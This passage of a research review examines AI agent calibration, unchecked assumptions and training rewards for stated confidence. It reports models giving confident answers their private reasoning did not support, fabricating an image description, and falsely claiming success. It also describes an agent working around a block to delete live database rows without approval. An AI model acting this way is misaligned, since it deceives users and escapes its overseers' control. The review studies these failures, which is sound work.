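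Other examples fit less well. One agent entered an invented name and email address in a web form, although its instructions prohibited inventing personal information. A robot put a red block in a red bowl when the task required a bowl of a different color. Both agents seem to have ignored or misread an instruction, so checking a fact would not have helped them.

Conversely, Wang and colleagues put some skipped checks in other categories. When an agent doesn't notice that a command has failed for lack of permission and continues as if it had worked, they count this as a failure to detect the state of the environment. They count a very similar example, in which later commands depend on the failed one, as an accumulation of earlier errors.

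The share of false assumptions would therefore not equal the share of skipped checks, even if the labels were perfect. Wang and colleagues attribute 27.5% of failures to a group of causes that includes false assumptions, memory limits and forgotten instructions, so false assumptions account for only part of that figure. A language model assigned most of the labels. On a set of 40 failures, its agreement with a human expert was 0.84 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, while two human experts agreed with each other at 0.61. These levels of agreement are good enough for broad comparisons but not for precise percentages.

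Wang and colleagues observed false assumptions in both short and long tasks, but forgetting mostly in long ones. Task length may matter more because it gives unchecked assumptions time to do damage than because it causes them.

### Misplaced certainty, saved effort or careless reporting

Suppose the agent at the online shop writes "root cause confirmed" without having tested whether an index is missing. The fix depends on why it skipped the test. It may be sure of the cause and see no need for a test, in which case making the test easier won't help. It may doubt the cause but think a test isn't worth the effort. Or it may know that it is guessing and hide this in its report, in which case better calibration won't help.

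The agent may have skipped the test to save effort, but that wouldn't explain why it wrote "confirmed". An agent with a good reason to skip a check can still report that it skipped it.

The most direct evidence is for careless reporting. Anthropic used automated summaries to review about 1.5 million training runs of Opus 5. The clearest worrying pattern was that the model gave confident answers its private reasoning did not support. In one puzzle about folding a cube, the model privately decided to go with B because the answer was "commonly B". It then told the user that only one option kept the diagonals consistent, as if it had worked through the folds. Most such cases were in mathematics, and exercises that reward a correct final answer may encourage guessing more than real work does.

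Mythos 5's internal activity also hints at this. When asked about a missing image, the model described it in detail. Anthropic used a tool that translates a model's internal activity into short descriptions, and these repeatedly described the answer as a fabrication. The tool can produce false descriptions, so this evidence is suggestive at best.

The evidence for **misplaced certainty** is weaker. In Nakayashiki's experiment, agents checked a memory that read as settled less often than a version without the ban, although both took the same effort to look up. But they checked it readily when they had four lookups, so they did not treat it as certain. In another of Anthropic's examples, Opus 5 worked around a block and deleted rows from a live database. The translation tool's output suggested that the model believed the user had approved this, which the user had not. If that reading is right,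 the model was mistaken rather than hiding a doubt.

Agents probably do some shallow searches to save effort. When asked to search a collection of papers exhaustively, Mythos 5 made one tool call and reported that nothing was relevant. The translations mentioned running out of tokens, though the model had 2.43 million left. But saving effort does not explain why some agents repeatedly verify the same answer, or why others called the right tool in SafeActBench and then acted without the record they needed.

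Researchers could separate the three explanations by copying a run just before the agent writes its report and asking the copy how likely the claim is to be true. A probability near 100% for an untested claim would point to misplaced certainty if such claims often turned out to be false. A lower probability would leave the other two explanations.

Researchers could then rerun the same step with two changes, separately and together. One change would give the agent the test result without its having to ask. The other would add a space to the report for how the agent had tested each claim. If the agent makes errors because it is saving effort, giving it the result should remove most of them. If the cause is careless reporting, the agent should use the added space to report its doubt, even when it still runs no test.

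The agent's own explanation after a mistake is a poor substitute for this experiment. In the release case, Claude eventually wrote that its prose "kept compressing away the load-bearing detail". That would make the mistake careless reporting, but Claude gave this explanation after the user had corrected it three times, and a model can produce a plausible account of an error without any record of the cause. Claude's first message fits all three explanations. Claude may have believed that one type of error was enough to judge the release, decided against a wider search, or known that its search was narrow and left that out.

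## How well tool-using agents judge their own confidence

Asking a copy of an agent how likely the agent's claim is to be true would help only if agents can judge this. Stated confidence is the easiest measure of uncertainty to collect, because any model can reply with a number. In most tests the number is too high, by an amount that depends on the tools, the difficulty of the task and how long the run has lasted.

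### Web search and code execution

In *The Confidence Dichotomy*, Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026) asked whether tools make agents more overconfident. Their pilot study tested one small model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, when it answered from memory, when it followed a prompt explaining how to use a tool, and when it used the tool after reinforcement learning (training that rewards correct answers). The tool was a search engine for factual questions (from the NQ and HotpotQA sets) and a program that runs Python code for maths problems (from the AIME competition and the MATH-500 set).

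The model stated its confidence in each answer. In the paper's later experiments, it gave this as a number from 0 to 100 in a marked part of the reply. To compare the three conditions fairly, the researchers averaged the model's confidence over only the questions it got wrong in all three. The table gives this average and the accuracy on all questions, in percent.

| Questions | Tool | Confidence when wrong: no tool | Prompted | Trained | Accuracy: no tool | Prompted | Trained |
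|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NQ | Search | 87.9 | 90.1 | 94.8 | 15.5 | 34.3 | 43.1 |
| HotpotQA | Search | 85.9 | 91.1 | 96.7 | 18.7 | 22.4 | 27.4 |
| AIME 2024 | Code | 96.8 | 91.5 | 86.8 | 12.2 | 4.4 | 18.2 |
| AIME 2025 | Code | 96.8 | 90.4 | 87.9 | 15.7 | 5.8 | 19.8 |
| MATH-500 | Code | 97.1 | 91.3 | 89.0 | 63.4 | 48.6 | 77.0 |

Confidence in wrong answers rose by 7 points on NQ and 11 on HotpotQA with search and training, but fell by 8 to 10 points with code and training. Xuan and colleagues therefore distinguish "evidence tools", such as search, from "verification tools", such as code execution.

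The contrast is real but smaller than those labels suggest. The model was about 87% confident in its wrong answers before it could search, and almost 90% confident in them when it could run code. By the usual measure, which covers right and wrong answers, calibration error was 69 points for the trained code agent on AIME 2024 but only 15 on MATH-500, and 53 for the trained search agent on NQ. The difficulty of the questions evidently mattered at least as much as the tool.

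The study also changed the tool and the subject together, since no question was open to both tools. And when a prompt alone told this small model to use code, its accuracy on AIME fell by almost two thirds, so some of its lost confidence may have come from programs that kept failing. Xuan and colleagues acknowledge that larger models may behave differently. (They also used reinforcement learning to improve the agents' calibration.)

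### Why a relevant page can raise confidence too much

Faulty code often produces an error message, but a search engine nearly always returns something, and useless pages look much like useful ones. Xuan and colleagues suggest that agents treat searching as due diligence and mistake pages that share words with the question for real support. This is plausible, though they didn't test it separately.

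In the online shop example, a page can be accurate and relevant but still be very weak evidence for the agent's guess. Suppose the agent thinks there is a 50% chance that a missing index is slowing the order page. It searches for "slow orders query missing index" and finds a clear article on how missing indexes slow down queries. The article would have come up whatever the real cause was, because the agent put its guess in the search.

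Bayes' rule gives the confidence the agent should have after finding a supporting page:

$$\Pr(\text{right} \mid \text{page}) = \frac{pa}{pa + (1-p)b}$$

Here *p* is the earlier confidence, *a* is the chance of finding such a page if the guess is right, and *b* is the chance of finding one if it is wrong. If *a* is 90% and *b* is 60%, confidence should rise from 50% to 60%. An agent that jumps to 90% is acting as if it would find a supporting page for a wrong guess only 10% of the time. The database's query plan is much better evidence, because it would look different if the index existed.

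Token probabilities can also overstate confidence. *Beyond Confidence* (2026) reports that a model gives very high probability to any name it copies from a page in its context, whether or not the page answers the question. On questions where every run failed, an existing confidence score based on these probabilities still averaged 87% of its peak. Replacing stated confidence with token probabilities therefore doesn't solve the problem for search agents.

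Mao (2026) points out in a thesis proposal, *When Does an Agent Know It Is Lost?*, that a confidently wrong action can lead to a misleading observation, which makes the agent more certain at the next step. At the shop, the agent might add an index at half past two and find at four o'clock that the page is fast again. The page is fast because the reporting job has finished, but the agent could take this as confirmation that the index worked.

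Running code doesn't protect an agent from overconfidence if the code tests the wrong thing. *Can Coding Agents Be General Agents?* (2026) describes coding agents that worked in business management software and almost always reported success, including when their work was wrong. The software rejected badly formed requests but accepted choices that broke company policy. One agent made up a rule that damaged LED boards must go in the fridge, and its code ran without errors. Running code supports a claim only if the result would have been different had the claim been false, which is only sometimes the case.

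### Confidence in a step and in the whole run

An agent may state its confidence in the step it is taking or in the success of the whole task. Lin and colleagues define calibration separately for each. At the step level it is the usual condition, applied to whether each step achieves its own aim: of the steps given 80%, 80% should do so. At the trajectory level,

$$\Pr(Y = 1 \mid \hat{R}(h_t) = r) = r,$$

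where *Y* is 1 if the whole task succeeds, and *R̂*(*h*ₜ) is the estimated chance of success given everything that has happened up to step *t*. The trajectory condition has to hold at every step separately. Of all the runs rated at 70% after step 10, 70% should succeed, and the same goes for step 20. Otherwise, an agent that was far too modest early on and far too sure later could look well calibrated on average.

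Perfect calibration at each step does not make an agent calibrated about the run. Suppose a task has two steps, each right 80% of the time, and the agent always states 80% for each. In 100 runs, each step goes wrong 20 times. How often both steps are right depends on which runs contain the errors:

| How the errors fall | Runs with at least one error | Runs with both steps right |
|---|---|---|
| Always in the same runs | 20 | 80 |
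| Independently | 36 | 64 |
| Never in the same run | 40 | 60 |

The agent states the same two numbers in all three cases, so nobody can work out the chance of success from those numbers alone. (Lin and colleagues note that the problem goes away if a step counts as right only when the task can still succeed after it. But nobody can observe that during a run, and estimating it is as hard as the original problem.)

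In the ALFWorld household tasks, errors tended to fall in the same runs, and multiplying the step accuracies of Alibaba's Qwen3.5-9B gave too low an estimate of error-free runs. It predicted that 49% of runs would have no wrong step in the first 20, but the true figure was 62%. Multiplying an agent's stated confidences can give too high an estimate. If an agent states 90% confidence in steps that are right 80% of the time, multiplying over four steps gives a 66% chance that all are right, but the true chance is 41% if errors are independent. In an experiment with chains of four questions, Lin and colleagues found calibration errors of 16 to 20 points on single questions and 36 to 53 points on whole chains.

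### What retries change

In the two-step table, any wrong step makes the task fail, but agents can often try again. Suppose the errors are independent, the agent notices half of them, and a second attempt is right 80% of the time. Each step is then right 88% of the time, and both steps are right 77% of the time, compared with 64% without retries. If the agent noticed every error, both steps would be right 92% of the time, which is higher than is possible without retries, even if the errors are correlated.

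These gains disappear if the second attempt fails for the same reason as the first. If the problem is a locked table, an agent that keeps adding different indexes will never fix it. A good estimate for the whole run therefore has to include how often the agent makes mistakes and how well it notices and repairs them.

Retries also use up steps, and agents in ALFWorld had at most 50. The test environment could calculate how far they were from the goal. After a first error, Qwen3.5-9B and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B got back to where they had been in about 60% of runs, but finished the task in only 10% and 8%, respectively. Lin and colleagues attribute this to the steps spent undoing the error, although runs with errors were probably also on harder tasks. When the agents made their first error, their average confidence in that action was 86% and 84%, respectively.

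### Newer models and longer runs

Lin and colleagues tested Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro on 300 HotpotQA questions in late August 2026. It succeeded on 72%, compared with 66% for the older Qwen2.5-32B, but its calibration error was about twice as large (25 points versus 12.5). Gemini overstated its chance of success by about 25 points early in its runs and by 61 points late, though the late figure comes from only 13 readings.

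The ALFWorld runs were much longer and showed the same drift toward overconfidence. Qwen3.5-9B understated its chance of success by 12 points in the first ten steps and overstated it by 42 points in the last ten. Llama-3.1-8B overstated its chance by 30 points in the first ten steps and by 83 points in the last ten.

This doesn't necessarily mean the agents grew more confident. Successful runs tend to finish early, so most runs still going at step 45 will fail. An agent that keeps estimating a 60% chance of success becomes badly overconfident because it ignores how long it has taken.

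For Qwen and Llama, the step number alone predicted success better than the agents' stated confidence. Forecasts based only on the step number had an AUROC of 0.76 for Qwen and 0.77 for Llama, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. The agents' own forecasts scored 0.53 for Qwen and 0.29 for Llama, so Llama was more likely to fail when it stated higher confidence. Gemini's stated confidence beat the step number on HotpotQA, where most runs were short and about the same length.

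Qwen's confidence in its individual steps was also too low, by 22 points early in the run and 31 points late, while its confidence in finishing the task was too high. Its forecast for the task evidently wasn't just a combination of its confidence in each step. The low confidence in steps is less surprising than it may seem, because steps were easy to get right: any action that didn't take the agent further from the goal counted as correct.

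Capable coding agents are overconfident too, even though they can run their code. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 Codex solved 35% of its tasks, Gemini 3 Pro 22% and Claude Opus 4.5 27%. All three overestimated their success, even in an adversarial review of the finished work. In the paper's worked example, the agent's estimated chance of success rose from 72% before any code existed to 78% during the work. This is only one example, and the search agents that Li and colleagues tested became less confident, going from 77% halfway through to 65% at the end, which was still about twice their success rate.

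*Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) compares three ways of prompting an agent for its confidence, and all three produced estimates above the actual success rate. The suggested reason is that agents tend to justify actions they have already committed to. The estimates were still somewhat useful for ranking runs, so a reviewer with limited time could start with the least confident ones, but an estimate of 80% should not be read as an 80% chance of success.

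### Combining uncertainty across steps

Other researchers leave the agent's own estimate aside and calculate one from the record of its run. Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *SAUP*, take an uncertainty *U*ᵢ for each of *N* steps, multiply it by a weight *W*ᵢ, and combine the results:

$$U = \sqrt{\frac{(W_1U_1)^2 + (W_2U_2)^2 + \dots + (W_NU_N)^2}{N}}$$

A step's uncertainty is high when the model gave low probability to the tokens it generated. Squaring the uncertainties makes one very uncertain step count for more. With equal weights of 1, uncertainties of 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.9 have an ordinary average of 0.30, but this formula gives 0.46.

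The weights are meant to reflect whether the agent is still on course. A separate language model scores how far the agent's work has moved from the question and how poorly each result fits the action that produced it. A statistical model then uses these scores to estimate whether the run is on course, moderately off course or far off course. The researchers trained this statistical model on runs that people had labelled.

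Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025) tested the method on HotpotQA, general knowledge questions from MMLU, and 229 yes-or-no questions from StrategyQA. The published version of their paper, *Uncertainty Propagation on LLM Agent*, reports AUROC gains of up to 20%, with the largest gains on StrategyQA.

| Method | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3 70B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking the agent to assess its answer | 0.533 | 0.577 | 0.689 |
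| Length-adjusted token probabilities, without combining steps | 0.554 | 0.557 | 0.710 |
| All steps, equal weights | 0.584 | 0.629 | 0.723 |
| All steps, weighted by distance only | 0.755 | 0.809 | 0.806 |
| All steps, learned weights | 0.787 | 0.783 | 0.809 |

Combining the steps helped only a little on its own. Most of the improvement came from the weights, which measure whether the agent has strayed from the subject. The simple version, which needs no hand-labelled runs, did about as well as the one with learned weights. On HotpotQA, GPT-4o scored 0.782 with equal weights and 0.778 with learned ones. SAUP is therefore good evidence that someone reading the whole record can spot failing runs. It is weaker evidence that the method tracks uncertainty from one step to the next, because the formula doesn't include which conclusions depend on which.

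### Uncertainty inherited from earlier decisions

Duan, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2025), in *UProp*, deal with that dependence directly. They divide the uncertainty of the decision *y*ₜ, for a task *x*, into two parts:

$$H(y_t \mid x) = H(y_t \mid y_{1:t-1}, x) + \sum_{i=1}^{t-1} I(y_t; y_i \mid y_{i+1:t-1}, x)$$

*H* is entropy, which measures how spread out the probabilities are. The first term on the right is how uncertain the agent is about its current decision, given all its earlier decisions. Each term in the sum is mutual information, which measures how much the current decision depends on an earlier one that could have gone differently.

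Suppose the agent at the shop is equally likely to blame a missing index or a locked table. If it blames the index, it always adds one, and if it blames the lock, it always moves the reporting job. Before the first decision, the second action has an entropy of one bit, all of it inherited from the first decision. Once the agent has made the first decision, the second has no uncertainty left. If it has blamed the index and is asked at step 2 whether to add one, it will say "certainly", even though the diagnosis is still uncertain, which is close to a definition of treating a guess as settled.

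UProp estimates the inherited uncertainty from ten sampled runs, because calculating it exactly would require following every possible path. At each step of a run, it samples ten possible decisions and continues from one of them. If the others are worded very differently from the one it followed, later steps inherit more uncertainty. UProp doesn't check whether each alternative would have changed what came later.

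On AgentBench's operating system tasks, where agents work at a Linux command line, UProp had an average AUROC of 0.771 across five models, including GPT-4.1 nano and DeepSeek-V3, compared with 0.748 for the best existing method. The scores were also close on StrategyQA, but both were low, at 0.628 and 0.593. Removing the inherited part from UProp lowered its AUROC on the Linux tasks by 4 to 7 points. That drop probably overstates the inherited part's value, because what remained did worse than a simple average of the same kind of uncertainty over all steps, and UProp beat that average by only 2.3 points.

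Duan and colleagues also found that in the first few steps most of the uncertainty came from the current decision, and after that most of it came from earlier decisions. This fits the shop example, although the sum of inherited uncertainty also has more terms as the run gets longer.

UProp can't detect a mistake that the agent makes every time. If the agent blames the index in all ten runs, the inherited uncertainty is close to zero, even if that diagnosis is wrong. UProp also needs a lot of computation, roughly a thousand model calls for a ten-step task. And if a step sends an email or deletes a file, the agent can't safely repeat it ten times outside a test copy.

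### Learning from finished runs

Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026), in *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, use a single run and learn from past ones which patterns go with failure. They calculate 48 features from the token probabilities of a finished run. These include how confidence changed between steps, how much it varied within a step, what it was at the start and end, and how long the run was. A simple formula turns the features **x** into an estimated chance of success:

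$$C = \sigma(\mathbf{w}^\top\mathbf{x} + b)$$

The function σ keeps the result between 0 and 1. The program learns the weights **w** and the constant *b* from runs marked as successes or failures. A version that uses only the most useful features did best. The table compares it with the agents' stated confidence on short factual questions (SimpleQA), graduate-level science questions (GPQA) and Humanity's Last Exam. Calibration error is in percentage points.

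| Benchmark | Calibration error, stated | Calibration error, learned | AUROC, stated | AUROC, learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | 12.1 | 6.8 | 0.655 | 0.752 |
| GPQA | 45.4 | 10.2 | 0.593 | 0.706 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 65.6 | 3.1 | 0.614 | 0.644 |

The last row shows why calibration isn't enough. The calibration error almost vanished, but the estimate was hardly better at distinguishing successes from failures. It probably reflected mainly how often agents fail on this exam. Lin and colleagues found an extreme case when they used past results to correct Llama's forecasts in ALFWorld. The calibration error fell to nearly zero because the corrected forecast was almost the same for every run, and its AUROC was 0.50.

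The learned patterns carried over to similar tasks but often failed on different ones. A program trained on SimpleQA worked slightly better on HotpotQA than one trained on HotpotQA, but its calibration error on GPQA was 30 points. Training on seven benchmarks together gave a calibration error of 12 points on GAIA, a set of harder research tasks that the program had not seen. Training directly on GAIA gave a higher error of 14 points but a better AUROC (0.69 compared with 0.65). The method also needs token probabilities, which some model makers don't provide.

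SAUP ranked runs better than the agents' self-assessments with all three models on all three of its benchmarks, and Zhang and colleagues' program did so on all three benchmarks in the table. An outside program can therefore detect uncertainty from earlier steps that the agent leaves out of its own estimate. None of these experiments gave the estimate back to the agent, so they don't show whether the agent would use it. Each score also covers a whole run or answer, so a score of 40% at the shop would be a good reason to review the agent's report but wouldn't direct anyone to the line at step 3. A score that needs the finished run may also arrive after the agent has changed the live database. Li and colleagues found that earlier readings predict failure poorly in long searches.

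## Training models to state and act on uncertainty

An outside program can score a finished run, but the agent has to choose its next step during the run. It would be better able to choose well if its training had taught it to report doubt and act on it. Developers train most reasoning models by reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for anything else. This reward does not encourage the model to report doubt or act on it, and several research groups have tried changing it.

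### Why scoring only correct answers encourages guessing

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) compares language models to students taking an exam that doesn't penalise wrong answers. A guess with probability *p* of being right earns *p* points on average, while "I don't know" earns zero, so guessing is better whenever the model has any chance of being right. A search tool doesn't change this, because the agent still gains by guessing when its searches find nothing useful.

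Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for admitting uncertainty. One of the nine, SWE-bench, tests whether models can repair real software and checks only whether the new code passes its tests. An agent that reports that it couldn't find the cause of a bug will therefore fail, even though it might have passed by submitting a doubtful repair.

If a grader scores only the repair, writing "probably" in the notes at step 3 doesn't affect the agent's score. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) notes that people often prefer confident, fluent answers, so training on human preferences may discourage hedges.

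Kalai and colleagues propose that each question state the penalty for a wrong answer. If the model should answer only when its confidence exceeds *t*, a correct answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points. For a threshold of 75%, the penalty is 3 points, so an answer with probability *p* of being correct earns *p* − 3(1 − *p*) points on average, which is positive only when *p* is above 75%.

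*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), a later version of the paper, tested this on 4,326 short factual questions. Four models, including Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5, answered each question twice and abstained if their two answers disagreed. This safeguard reduced errors, but it also cut Gemini's accuracy from 71% to 61%, so a developer who cared about accuracy would have rejected it. When the question stated a scoring rule equivalent to losing one point per error, the safeguard raised Gemini's average score from 0.46 to 0.55. The other three models showed the same pattern.

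Stating the rule didn't make the models good at judging their own answers, though. They abstained more often when the stakes were higher, but with penalties of 3 or 9 points, all four scored below zero without the safeguard, which is worse than if they had never answered.

*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) objects that Kalai and colleagues attribute false answers to missing knowledge and the incentive to guess, but don't separate the two causes by experiment. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) lists other explanations, such as a proof that no language model can avoid false answers on every possible input. Training the same model with two different rewards would directly test the effect of the incentive.

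### A reward that includes confidence

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, did this. Their model gives an answer and a confidence *q* between 0 and 1, and it earns

$$R = Y - (q - Y)^2,$$

where *Y* is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The second part is the squared gap between the stated confidence and the outcome. For an answer with a 60% chance of being right, the rewards are:

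| Stated confidence | Reward if right | Reward if wrong | Average | Average with correctness alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.51 | −0.09 | 0.27 | 0.60 |
| 0.6 | 0.84 | −0.36 | 0.36 | 0.60 |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | −1.00 | 0.20 | 0.60 |

With correctness alone, the model earns the same whatever confidence it states. With the new reward, it earns most by stating 0.6. For an answer with probability *p* of being right, the average reward works out as

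$$\mathbb{E}[R] = p^2 - (q - p)^2.$$

The subtracted term is zero only when the stated confidence equals the true probability. The first term rises with *p*, so the model should still give the answer most likely to be right.

This second property depends on the penalty, and Damani and colleagues note that a logarithmic penalty, another standard way to score forecasts, lacks it. Under that penalty, an honest answer with a 60% chance of being right would earn about −0.07 on average, less than the 0 earned by a deliberately absurd answer with a stated confidence of 0.

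The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, each supplied with paragraphs of text. They removed one of the two paragraphs needed for the answer from a third of the questions, and both from another third. They then tested the model on similar questions and on six other question sets. The third row of the table gives results with a second language model added, trained only to judge the first one's answers. Accuracy is in percent and calibration error in percentage points.

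| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA calibration error | Accuracy on other sets | Calibration error on other sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7 | 53 | 53.3 | 40 |
| Correctness reward | 63.0 | 37 | 53.9 | 46 |
| Correctness reward and a separate judge | 63.0 | 7 | 53.9 | 24 |
| Calibration reward | 62.1 | 3 | 56.2 | 21 |

On HotpotQA, the new reward almost eliminated the calibration error and lowered accuracy by about one point. On mathematics problems, the model trained with it had a calibration error of 10 points, compared with 26 for the model trained with the correctness reward, and accuracy was nearly identical. This is good evidence that incentives affect calibration, since the model started with the same knowledge under both rewards.

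The correctness reward also reduced calibration error on HotpotQA, probably because accuracy rose towards the model's already high confidence. But the model's stated confidence was no better than chance at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones (AUROC 0.50).

Instructions alone did little to improve calibration. When Damani and colleagues told the correctness-trained model to analyse its uncertainty before stating a confidence, its calibration error fell only from 37 to 34 points. The model trained with the calibration reward had an error of only 9 points even when they told it to skip that analysis.

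The error of 21 points on the other question sets is still large. When asked the same unfamiliar question repeatedly, the model also sometimes gave incompatible answers, each with high confidence. At the online shop, such a model might give 80% confidence to a missing index in one run and to a locked table in the next.

### When search agents learn to expect failure

Damani and colleagues trained a model that answers from text it already has. Xuan and colleagues, after comparing search and code tools, applied the same idea to agents that find their own evidence. They trained three Qwen models with 3 to 7 billion parameters to search a 2018 copy of Wikipedia. They rewarded the answer and stated confidence together and deducted points for replies in the wrong format.

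With Damani and colleagues' reward, the smallest agent became much better calibrated, but its accuracy on NQ fell by almost half, from 43.1% to 22.3%. A likely reason is that an agent that states a confidence of 0 gets a reward of 0 whether it is right or wrong, so once it does this habitually, it gains nothing by finding better answers. Even a well-calibrated agent gets an average reward of only 0.01 on questions it has a 10% chance of getting right.

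Xuan and colleagues therefore designed a reward that always pays more for a right answer than for a wrong one:

$$R = \begin{cases} 1 + \beta_1\left[1 - (1-q)^2\right] & \text{if right} \\ -\beta_2 q^2 & \text{if wrong} \end{cases}$$

The weights β₁ and β₂ set how much confidence affects the reward. If both are 1, the reward is the earlier one plus an extra point for each right answer, and the hard question is worth 0.11 instead of 0.01. The table compares the three rewards on NQ and on SimpleQA-verified, a set of questions unlike those used in training.

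| Model | Reward | NQ accuracy | NQ calibration error | SimpleQA accuracy | SimpleQA calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | Correctness | 43.1 | 52.8 | 34.8 | 61.0 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Damani | 22.3 | 9.1 | 21.2 | 2.7 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Xuan | 45.5 | 30.3 | 36.6 | 19.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Correctness | 61.1 | 36.3 | 40.7 | 44.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Damani | 65.2 | 22.1 | 24.4 | 5.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Xuan | 69.3 | 23.8 | 40.9 | 15.0 |
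| Qwen3-4B | Correctness | 45.7 | 45.2 | 42.2 | 28.7 |
| Qwen3-4B | Damani | 28.5 | 11.5 | 33.1 | 3.6 |
| Qwen3-4B | Xuan | 45.5 | 27.2 | 41.8 | 10.6 |

The new reward reduced calibration error in every case, while accuracy stayed about the same or improved. It also did better than two other baselines. Adjusting the correctness-trained agent's confidence after training reduced the 3B model's calibration error on NQ by only about 3 points, and penalizing the agent for excessive searching reduced it by about 5.

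The improvement in calibration carried over to a live web search service, where accuracy barely changed, and to maths problems solved with code. On the maths problems, training with the new reward cut calibration error from 15 to 6 points on MATH-500 and from 69 to 57 on the harder AIME 2024, where calibration remained poor.

The scores suggest that the agents seldom used the middle of the confidence scale. For the 3B and 4B models, calibration error was almost identical to the Brier score, the average squared gap between confidence and outcome. The two are equal when an agent states only 0% or 100%. If the agents mostly did this, they learned to sort their answers into likely right and likely wrong, but not to express intermediate confidence.

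Which of the two rewards works better isn't settled either. *DualStake* (Xu, Liang and colleagues, 2026) compared them using Qwen2.5-7B on eight question sets. Damani and colleagues' reward gave an average accuracy of 36.7% and a calibration error of 19 points, against 33.5% and 30 points for Xuan and colleagues' reward. The agent trained on correctness alone had an accuracy of 37.0% and a calibration error of 52 points. Including confidence in the reward helped in both studies, but the best formula seems to depend on training details.

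### Rewarding confidence before the final answer

All of these rewards score confidence at the end of the task. They could still affect intermediate conclusions, because reinforcement learning also changes what the agent writes before its final answer. If keeping "probably" in its notes led to better final confidence estimates, training could make the agent do so more often. But an agent could also get much of the reward by learning how often it fails, without identifying which of its inferences are doubtful.

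Xu and colleagues applied the reward one step earlier. Their agent states its confidence after each search and again after answering. Before calibration training, the confidence it stated after the last search was better calibrated than the confidence it stated after answering, although it had seen the same evidence both times.

The final rating seemed to depend heavily on the earlier one. In runs with wrong answers, the researchers replaced the model's internal activity at one point with the average from runs with right answers. Doing this at the earlier rating raised the final confidence by up to five times as much as doing it at the last word of the answer. An agent can therefore treat an early "90%" as a premise, and may repeat it in the report without reassessing the evidence.

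They then rewarded both ratings using

$$R = (2a - 1)\,c,$$

where *a* measures how well the answer matches the correct one, from 0 to 1, and *c* is the stated confidence, with values outside the range 0.1 to 0.9 counted as the nearest limit. Average calibration error fell to 18 points, slightly better than with Damani and colleagues' reward, and AUROC was 0.71. But this formula can't teach an agent to say 60%. If an answer is either fully right or fully wrong and has a 60% chance of being right, the average reward is 0.2*c*, so the agent earns most by stating 90% or more.

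Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, trained a Qwen2.5-7B agent doing household tasks in ALFWorld to state at each step how likely it was to finish the task. The reward depended on the squared difference between each estimate and the final result, the same measure Damani and colleagues used. Four versions of this training cut calibration error from 42 points to between 5 and 12.

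Much of that improvement came from the agent learning that failure was common. Its average confidence fell from 48% to between 8% and 16%, closer to the 6% of steps that belonged to successful runs. Hathidara has better evidence from the first three steps, where AUROC rose from 0.69 to between 0.74 and 0.79. The agent became better at recognising which tasks it would fail, but no better at telling a good attempt from a bad one at the same task. In TextWorld, another text-based game, it did become better at telling such attempts apart, but only in the early steps.

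Even a perfect estimate of the run's chance of success would not measure confidence in an intermediate conclusion. Suppose the agent at the shop blames a missing index at step 3, then discovers the locked table at step 20 and fixes the problem. Because the run succeeds, the reward is greater for high confidence at step 3, even though the diagnosis was wrong. That confidence is correct as a forecast of the run, but it doesn't show whether to trust the diagnosis.

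Models also need to re-estimate their confidence during conversations. *Confidence Should Be Calibrated More Than One Turn Deep* (2026) reports that a user's persuasion can make a model's confidence less accurate from one turn to the next. The researchers trained for calibration at each turn and then used the confidence to choose between possible replies, which made the replies more accurate and consistent. This is one of the few cases where better confidence changed what a model said, although a separate procedure chose the reply.

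### Training on critiques of single actions

Another approach is to judge the action itself instead of the agent's confidence. Saeidi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CAST*, trained customer-service agents that can change orders, issue refunds and look up records. Their method has three stages:

1. A Qwen3-32B agent attempts 500 retail tasks five times each. A group of other language models then labels every action as valid or invalid and explains why.
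2. A smaller model, the critic, learns to give the same verdicts and explanations using only what the agent knew at that step.
3. The critic reviews actions in new runs before the agent carries them out, and the agent revises those the critic rejects. The successful runs become training examples for a smaller agent.

The labels cover three kinds of error: breaking a company rule, using the wrong tool and "hallucination", which includes acting on an unsupported assumption. If an agent assumes which of two orders a customer meant and begins a refund, the critic should reject the refund before it goes through.

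The next table gives success rates in percent for one attempt and for four attempts in a row at the same task. The agents trained only on retail tasks, so the airline tasks test whether the training transfers.

| Agent | Retail, one attempt | Retail, all four | Airline, one attempt | Airline, all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, untrained | 7.2 | 6.1 | 32.5 | 24.0 |
| 4B, trained on successful runs only | 27.6 | 12.2 | 13.5 | 8.0 |
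| 4B, CAST | 26.1 | 16.5 | 19.0 | 12.0 |
| 4B, CAST with critic | 28.3 | 9.6 | 27.5 | 10.0 |
| 8B, untrained | 14.1 | 5.2 | 13.5 | 8.0 |
| 8B, trained on successful runs only | 27.6 | 12.2 | 14.0 | 6.0 |
| 8B, CAST | 30.0 | 14.8 | 9.5 | 6.0 |
| 8B, CAST with critic | 29.8 | 13.0 | 20.5 | 12.0 |

Most of the retail gain came from training on successful runs, which needs no critiques. CAST added a little, mainly by making the agents more consistent. Transfer was mixed, as the 4B agent did worse on airline tasks than before any training, while the 8B agent did better with its critic. On telephone-service tasks, the 8B agent with its critic succeeded four times in a row on 28% of tasks, up from 6% for the untrained model, but there were only 18 of these tasks.

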